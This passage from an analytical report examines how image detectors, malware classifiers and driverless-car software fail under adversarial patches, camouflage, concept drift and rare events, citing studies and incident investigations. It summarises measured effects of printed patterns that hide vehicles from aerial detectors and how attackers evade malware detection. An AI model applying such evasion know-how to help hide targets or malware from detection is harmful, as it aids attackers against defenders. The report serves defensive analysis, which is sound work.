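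| Car and pattern | Side street, 40 m | Car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Grey car, roof poster | 75% | 49% |
| White car, roof poster | 72% | 25% |
| Grey car, ground strips | 57% | Not tested |
| White car, ground strips | 25% | Not tested |

The roof posters worked less well at 60 metres, but the scene and the pattern also differed, so height may not be the only reason. The confidence score for a blue car in the shade of the same car park fell by 79%. In the side street, shade made no difference to the grey car and helped to hide the white one. The posters also worked on moving cars, reducing the scores by 66% and 71%.

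Lowering a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the threshold for reporting an object. Suppose that threshold is 0.5 and an unaltered car scores 0.9. A 75% reduction lowers the score to about 0.23, so the detector misses the car, but a 25% reduction leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. With these numbers, the weakest patterns in the table would usually have failed to hide the car.

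All the weather in these tests was simulated by software that added rain, snow, fog and other effects to the pictures. The simulated weather reduced the roof poster's average effect in the side street from 71% to 62%, and the strips' from 81% to 71%. The strips worked better than the poster in edited pictures but worse on real ground, which is a reason to distrust results that nobody has checked outdoors.

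*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) provides new results for edited pictures, but its field results repeat the figures from Du and colleagues. In the edited pictures, a computed roof pattern cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern cut it to 20%. Simulated weather alone cut it to 34%, and weather combined with the computed pattern cut it to 7%.

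Woo and Lee conclude that designing patterns with simulated weather in mind has no benefit, because those patterns reduced the detector's confidence less. But their table shows that the same patterns reduced average precision slightly more, in both clear and bad simulated weather, and a missed vehicle matters more to an attacker than a low confidence score. The study used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, so it does not show how well such patterns work against the newest detectors.

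### Tyres on Russian bombers

Publicly available pictures show car tyres on Russian bombers and fighters. A satellite picture taken on 28 August 2023, for example, shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage.

Russia has not explained why it puts tyres on its aircraft, according to Xataka On's *Russia Has Been Camouflaging Some of Its Fighters and Bombers With Tires*, so their purpose has to be inferred. In September 2024, The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remarks as confirmation of its earlier theory,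 while The Defense Post says only that the tyres are probably meant to have this effect.

Moore's remark is informed testimony about how such models behave, but it does not establish what Russian commanders intended or whether the tyres saved any aircraft. It is also unclear how much the case involves machine learning. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres break up an aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse missiles that compare sensor data with stored images. This matching can be done without a trained model.

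The same uncertainty applies to ships. Russia painted large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships black around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow cruise missiles supplied by its allies. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* says the paint was very likely meant to hide the ships' outlines from the missile's image matching.

Putting tyres on an aircraft's wings requires no access to a model's parameters. If the tyres do fool trained software, they do so through distribution shift, because the training pictures showed aircraft without tyres on their wings. The defender can collect pictures of aircraft with tyres and retrain the software, but Xataka On points out that the enemy can then switch to another covering. Each new covering may cost very little, while each round of retraining needs new pictures, labels and tests.

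### The case that tailored patterns matter little

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They put printed patterns on a Jeep and drove it through woodland and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They tested three detectors, each trained on different pictures, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three. Digitally adding patterns to images cut detection almost to zero. Printed patterns disrupted detection only when the drone was low, for example by making the software treat the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the patterns.

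Du and colleagues had some success from 130 and 200 feet. Both results can be right, because a pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which varies with the lens and the size of the pattern as well as the height. But military aircraft may film from many miles away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would then have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too big to fit on anything that moves.

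Video gives the detector many chances to identify a vehicle. Even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, at 30 frames per second the software would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it if the detections were evenly spaced. But the pattern's results tend to be similar in frames filmed from the same angle, so the correct detections might come in a burst and leave the vehicle hidden for a long time afterwards.

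A defender can also run detectors at several image scales or add other sensors, such as radar, which printed patterns don't affect. Radar detectors can be fooled in other ways. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues cut a radar detector's average precision from 57% to 32% by placing small metal reflectors on vehicles. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors raised its precision to 56%. In practice, the reflectors would also attract attention because they show up as bright spots.

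Simple methods sometimes do more damage than tailored ones. The RAND researchers found that a carefully computed disturbance cut the accuracy of software that identifies people by their voices from 82% to 70%, while a slight reduction in the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the related point that an attacker who can get into the computer system will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI more practical than a mathematical one.

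Raff and colleagues approach the problem from the defender's side. Developers can make a model robust, meaning hard to fool, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

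z = A × p.

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. This threshold does not account for training, which can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should accept the risk or reduce it by other means.

### When the attacker is a state

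A vandal who wants to cause a crash can knock down a stop sign, which affects human drivers too and requires no knowledge of software. Few vandals would gain anything by altering the sign to fool image recognition instead. A state at war has much more to gain from hiding a missile launcher this way, and it can pay engineers to work on the problem for years.

An army also has better access to the detector it wants to fool. Du and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, and consider this realistic if the detector's maker used published software or if the attacker can obtain a copy and take it apart. An army can recover crashed enemy drones, and its intelligence services can break into networks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of testing in the US Air Force, warns that an opponent may reach an AI component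 through ordinary weaknesses in computer security.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an intruder in a military network could do worse things than study its image recognition. That is true of an intruder who stays, but a spy who copies the model once and leaves could still help design patterns that work months later, unless the defender has replaced the model by then.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also changes. The full equation from Raff and colleagues can count a successful attack as more harmful than an ordinary error. If an attack does ten times as much harm, with the other numbers unchanged, the robust model can be 8.7 percentage points less accurate without doing more harm overall. If the harms are equal but the enemy has altered a fifth of the vehicles in view, it can be 19 points less accurate. Both results assume that robust models stop every attack, which no known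 method guarantees. An army also cannot estimate p from peacetime experience, because the enemy may save its best patterns for the first day of a war.

Even a well-funded laboratory cannot make a roof poster visible from 150 miles away. Distance is less of an obstacle to fooling a small attack drone that guides itself to a vehicle, because its camera views the target from close up in the last seconds of flight.

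How armies use the software may matter more than the quality of the pattern. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues examine, there is too much imagery for people to watch, so analysts review only what the software flags. A brightly coloured pattern that any analyst would notice can then succeed, because the software doesn't flag the image and no analyst sees it. Adhikari and colleagues make the same argument for using patterns instead of nets.

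A successful evasion also leaves no record, because a missed vehicle looks the same in the logs as an empty field. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, in which the side that adapted faster had the advantage. They estimate that engineers could send out a finished software fix within hours, but that training staff would take weeks. Discovering the attack could take any length of time, because it depends on luck and on how often people check pictures that the software has rejected.

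Decoys cause false alarms instead of misses, and the RAND study did not examine them. Both armies in Ukraine have used dummy weapons. Suppose ten real launchers stand among 40 good copies, and a detector identifies 80% of each as launchers. It reports 40 launchers, of which only eight are real, so its precision is 20%. The side using the copies doesn't need to know anything about the detector, and the copies may fool people as well.

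Tests on real military systems are needed to show whether tailored patterns would work against them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on the subject. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because earlier defences often failed against attacks their designers had not foreseen. It also produced public software for comparing attacks and defences. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is closer to the question RAND raised. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, with physical alterations among its methods.

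## Malware detectors facing attackers who adapt

Attempts to fool image recognition have mostly been experiments, but malware detectors face real opponents every day. Malware is software designed to do harm, for example by stealing passwords or locking files for a ransom. Criminals earn nothing from malware that a detector stops, so they keep changing it. Companies therefore have years of experience with opponents who adapt, while many military systems would fully face such opponents only in a war.

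### How a detector classifies a program

The simplest antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware. A learned detector looks for features that malware tends to share, so it can flag a program that nobody has seen before. For an Android app, it lists the permissions the app requests, the phone functions its code uses and the internet addresses it contains. Each possible item is recorded as 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. A simple detector computes a weighted sum of these values, as the original Epic sepsis model does with its inputs, and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. A torch app that requests permission to send text messages might get a high total, because few legitimate torch apps need it.

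Other detectors run the program in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and record what it does. This takes longer, and programs may behave differently there. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that detectors trained on sandbox records did much worse on users' computers. Training on records from those computers helped, but results still fell well short of earlier published figures.

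Malware labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Researchers often count an app as malware if at least four products flag it and as harmless if none does, and discard the rest. These labels are a proxy for whether an app is malicious. Malware that no product flags counts as harmless, so tests based on these labels overlook the most successful evasions.

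### Why attackers cause concept drift

Unlike a sepsis alarm, a malware detector faces attackers who have a reason to change their programs to evade it. *Trident* (2026) describes a cycle in which defenders update their detectors and attackers modify their malware in response, often checking early versions against public detection tools. Features that once indicated a harmless program may then indicate malware, a change known as concept drift. New kinds of malware also change the mix of inputs.

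Harmless apps also change as Android and its programming tools develop. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, especially in code structure. A fall in a detector's accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to attackers alone.

### How the order of training and testing hides drift

Researchers can miss drift altogether if they mix old and new programs in a test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-examined published Android detectors using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. One detector, DREBIN, uses a weighted sum like the one above. Another, MaMaDroid, analyses the pattern of calls between functions in an app's code. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision, P, with recall, R, the share of malware that the detector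 finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect detector scores 1, and a low value of either P or R pulls the score down.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Random mixing is likely to put samples from every malware family into the training data, so the detector is seldom tested on anything new. Testing on older apps gives a similar advantage, because the detector has often been trained on later variants of the same malware.

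The scores in that row are averages over 24 months. Performance declined over that period, fastest for MaMaDroid. On average, DREBIN found 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid 20%, although about three-quarters of their alarms were correct. A deep-learning detector that used DREBIN's features did worse than DREBIN for the first few months but better later, with an average score of 0.64.

The share of malware in a test also affects a detector's score. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malware, but estimates for real Android apps range from 6% to about 19%. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data that was 90% malware and tested it on newer apps. When they changed only the share of malware in the test, its score rose from 0.30 at 10% malware to 0.96 at 90%.

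### Drift measured in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on the first two years and never updated them. The best one at the start used gradient-boosted trees, like Epic's second sepsis model:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
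|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1% |

F1 fell sharply in 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and fell again in 2024. The dataset has relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which lowers precision and may explain part of both falls. The share of malware missed is a safer measure of decay because it does not depend on how common malware is. An outdated detector misses most malware while raising fewer false alarms than before, so its failure is easy to overlook.

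Windows detectors seem to have declined more slowly than Android detectors, though over a shorter period. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector's score fell from 0.95 on programs from mid-2023 to 0.91 on programs from the second half of 2024. The researchers who made this comparison were promoting a rival method, whose score fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The platform, data and time span all differ from the Android studies, so the slower decline does not show that Windows malware changes less.

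### What real attackers do

Research on evasion, including the experiments with altered road signs, often assumes an attacker who computes gradients, using the model's mathematics to find the most damaging change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved computing gradients.

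Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

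This sample cannot rule out sophisticated attacks. It contains only pages that the software classified with low confidence, and a skilled attacker would aim for a confident verdict of "safe", so such a page might never have reached the experts. The researchers say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that they do not, this time for software that detects network intrusions, but relies on the same earlier work. It adds the plausible reason that outsiders can rarely inspect such a detector or send it test inputs.

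Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to a machine-learning product with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to stop. Raff and colleagues note that academics without malicious intent carried out some of the attacks that the literature calls "real-world", and that it is unclear who would want to repeat them.

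Cost probably explains much of this. A criminal wants money and will choose the cheapest method that works. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. States have more to spend and more to gain, so what criminals do is weak evidence of what a state would do.

### Retraining, layers and human review

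The main response to drift is to label new programs and retrain. Labelling every program would be too expensive, so defenders usually pick those the detector is least sure about. Another response is to withhold uncertain verdicts and put those programs in quarantine until a person has checked them. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the two for DREBIN over the 24 months. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day, which gives the last column:

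| Response | Programs to check | Average F1 | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Label 1%, retrain monthly | 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Quarantine uncertain programs | 10,283 | 0.72 | 129 |
| Label 10%, retrain monthly | 7,189 | 0.80 | 90 |
| Label everything, retrain monthly | 71,988 | 0.82 | 900 |

The first nine days of labelling bring more than half of the possible gain. Quarantine achieves about as much but takes 14 times the work, and it makes users wait for programs that may be harmless. It did not help MaMaDroid, whose score fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

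Retraining slows the decline without stopping it. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that labels 400 apps a month, which takes about five days of work. Its F1 was 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025, while the best comparable detector without updates fell to 0.36. A second method with the same labelling budget reached only 0.21 in the last period, so labels alone are not enough. Reliable labels may also arrive late, because VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. A detector that learns from last month's programs will therefore learn some wrong answers.

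Defenders also use several layers of checks. At Facebook, the first layers of the spam filter block bulk attacks, and deep learning examines the few messages that reach the last layer. A spammer has to get past every layer and, because the verdict is not immediate, finds it harder to tell which one caught the message.

Suppose a malware detector has three layers, each of which misses 30% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2.7% of malware but flag about 3% of harmless programs. In practice, a new kind of malware may well get past several layers at once. More components also add more places for faults. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and that improving each model did not remove them.

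Human review is the most expensive defence per program. Each day, VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million samples, while one company can label 80. People can therefore check only a tiny fraction, and if they check only uncertain cases, they will miss the malware that the detector passed with high confidence.

### Weaknesses held in reserve

Armed forces use many of the same operating systems and office programs as companies, so similar detectors can protect their networks. In a primer for CSET, Andrew Lohn treats the vulnerabilities of machine learning as a danger to the military, intelligence services and civilians. Little public information exists about which detectors military networks run or how much malware those detectors miss.

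A lack of successful attacks may be weaker evidence of safety for a military malware detector than for a civilian one. Criminals have to use a weakness to profit from it, and repeated use exposes it, but a state that discovers the same weakness may save it for the first day of a war.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that attackers know a serious weakness in a detector. If criminals know it, the chance that they use it and get noticed is 30% in any month. The chance of a year with no noticed attack is then 0.7¹², or 1.4%, and after such a year the probability that they know the weakness falls from 50% to about 1.4%. If a state knows it and the monthly chance of noticed use is only 1%, the chance of a year with no noticed attack is 89%. The probability then falls only to 47%, so such a year gives the military almost no evidence about whether the state knows the weakness.

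Some evidence suggests that frequent use exposes an attack. Apruzzese (2022) notes that a phishing site becomes useless once it is reported and blocklisted, and that most phishing attacks fail. Phishers therefore need many attempts, which give defenders many examples to learn from. The other half of the argument lacks direct support. No public case appears to document a state keeping a weakness in a malware detector in reserve, although a state that kept one secret would leave no such record.

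A saved weakness might not work when needed. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at their first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system and the model's parameters. A state could rehearse on a copy, but the copy would have to match the real network closely. The defender may also retrain the detector before the attack, or fix the weakness after a criminal has used it elsewhere. States spy in peacetime too, and each operation risks revealing their methods. The argument is therefore strongest for a military network that rarely updates its detector and runs software similar to what an enemy can buy.

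### Frequency, feedback and the cost of one failure

Suppose defenders notice a weakness after k successful attacks and need r days to fix it. If a attacks succeed each day and each costs c, the total loss is roughly

(k + a × r) × c.

If it takes 20 attacks to discover a weakness and three days to fix it, and each attack costs $5,000, the loss depends on how often attacks occur. At ten a day, discovery takes two days and another 30 attacks occur during the fix, so the loss is 50 × $5,000, or $250,000. At one a month, the loss is only about $100,000, but discovery takes 20 months. Frequent attacks do more damage while engineers prepare a fix, but they also lead to much earlier discovery.

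Faster feedback helps only if the defender can withstand the losses that come before it. Rangers may still catch a poacher on a later visit, which CSET contrasts with a temporary failure in combat. If malware disables an air-defence network during the first raid, the defenders may learn of the weakness within minutes, but a fix the next day will not undo the damage.

A military can make up for some of the missing experience by having people attack its detectors in peacetime. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Each report gives the defender feedback without the harm of a real failure. But a state that has found a weakness has little reason to report it for a bounty.

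## Driverless cars in rare situations

Ordinary but rare events, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, are a greater danger with driverless cars than deliberate deception. The software has had few examples of such events to learn from. Few people try to deceive the cars the way criminals deceive malware detectors, and the stickered stop signs described earlier were experiments. The software detects objects around the car, classifies them, predicts where each will go and plans a path that avoids them. An error at any of these steps can kill someone within seconds. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes this brittleness in rare situations as performance "cliffs".

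### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The car, a Volvo with Uber's software and an operator in the driver's seat, was traveling at about 45 mph.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, did so 0.4 seconds later. The software classified her as follows:

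| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
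| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history.

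The NTSB found that the design made no provision for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. Even without the right label, several seconds of stored positions would have shown something moving sideways into the car's lane.

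Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have left just enough room, but the software only predicted a collision at 1.2 seconds, which was too late to stop.

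The software then held off braking for one more second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Its decision rule gave a lot of weight to false alarms and relied on the operator to catch the misses. After that second, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

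The operator had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber's software switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

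Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). But engineers had studied this crash in detail by then, so the claim is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different rare event.

### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

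In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but this car should have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, Cruise recalled its software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

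### Waymo and school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended the stop sign on its side. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. A Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

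Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025. The company's software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature did not cause the fault until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

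Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November, so the December recall of 3,067 vehicles required no further software update. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Waymo's violations continued, and by 1 December it had received its 20th citation in Austin, the city's school district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district also said that Waymo had refused to stop operating while students were boarding and leaving buses. By late January the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

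One of these incidents had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January, the first vehicle to do so. To resolve its uncertainty, the car's software sent a question to an assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

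In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That period includes the summer holidays, when school buses run much less.

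NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school. She had minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before it hit her, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model and assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the car. One question for NHTSA is how the cars should behave near schools at drop-off time.

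### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence comes from Waymo and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The IIHS published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. Waymo's researchers wrote the earlier study in the table, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which was peer-reviewed.

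| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | 60–76% |

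Kusano and colleagues published their interval. The other intervals are calculated from crash counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The 95% reduction, for example, implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the IIHS figure compares 64 Waymo crashes with 900,509 human crashes over 222 billion miles.

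IIHS and Waymo found similar reductions in injury crashes, of 81% and 82% respectively. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars.

All these analyses rely on mileage figures from Waymo. The Waymo and IIHS comparisons include drunk and distracted people among the human drivers, so they do not show how the cars compare with careful drivers. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles. The Austin figure means very little because, at the study's average human rate, a driver would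 have about two crashes over that distance.

Waymo's cars can also have a low average crash rate despite the school-bus fault, because the violations that Waymo linked to the fault caused no collisions.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

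(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time.

The same bound works for miles. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in three cities, a reduction of 100% in each. The bounds, in crashes per million miles, are less uniform:

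| City | Miles driven | Upper bound | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles data support a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, the cars' true rate could still be higher than the human rate. The Austin result is borderline because a two-sided interval, the kind Waymo uses, replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and raises the bound to 0.18.

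Deaths are much rarer than crashes. US traffic kills somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of about 560,000 miles. Even if the same software had driven all those miles without killing anyone, the upper bound on its death rate would have been about five deaths per million miles, hundreds of times the national rate.

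Military tests are usually much smaller. If a weapon identifies the right target in all 300 test engagements, its failure rate could still be 1%. An army that used it 10,000 times might hit the wrong thing 100 times. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the army would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Let s be the share of uses that take place in new conditions, p₁ the failure rate in the tested conditions and p₂ the rate in the new ones. The overall failure rate is

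(1 − s) × p₁ + s × p₂.

Testing puts an upper limit only on p₁, the failure rate in the conditions tested. Suppose all 300 tests took place in clear weather, 40% of the fighting takes place in snow, and the weapon fails 30% of the time in snow. The overall failure rate could then be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%, and more clear-weather tests would barely change that figure.

Trials that resemble one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the army ran 30 tests at each of ten sites, and the result depended almost entirely on the site, the 300 tests would provide about as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

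A new software release can change the failure rate even when the roads stay the same. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus fault. Waymo combines many releases in its crash statistics because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It says it tests each release separately before using it, but those tests did not prevent this fault.

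### Armed drones in their final approach

Some small attack drones use image recognition for the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link to the operator. The operator may choose the target and leave the software to follow it, or the software may also pick out targets by type. Following a target can fail much as Uber's software did, even though it seems easier than picking one out. If smoke hides a truck for a second, the software may treat the truck as a new object when it reappears, or follow a different vehicle.

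It is hard to find public test reports on these drones that give the number of trials, the conditions and the failures. The best available guides are the image-recognition results described earlier, such as Maven's much lower success rate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Those results show that a change of scenery can greatly affect performance, but the tests did not involve drones attacking a target, so they don't show how often a drone would hit the wrong vehicle.

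Drones also give engineers less to learn from. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash down to tenths of a second because the car and its records survived. An attack drone destroys itself, and the jamming that makes automatic guidance necessary can also stop the drone from sending back video. The army may never learn whether a missing drone hit its target, a wreck or a civilian car.

The other large difference is the safe fallback, an action that limits harm when a system cannot cope. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down when snow covers the road. A driverless car can usually stop and wait for help, and its owner can keep it off the road. According to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened their weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy.

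These fallbacks are not always safe. Uber relied on an operator who was looking away, Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, and a remote assistant sent a Waymo car past a school bus. But each company could build a safer option into the next version.

A drone in its final approach has fewer options than a driverless car. A winged drone cannot stop, and one with rotors can hover only until its battery runs out or someone shoots it down. It can turn away and crash in an empty field, if there is one nearby and the software can recognise it. It cannot ask a person what to do if its signal is jammed. Breaking off the attack also wastes the weapon and may leave a dangerous enemy in place, so a commander may set a lower threshold for attacking than a carmaker would accept for driving on.

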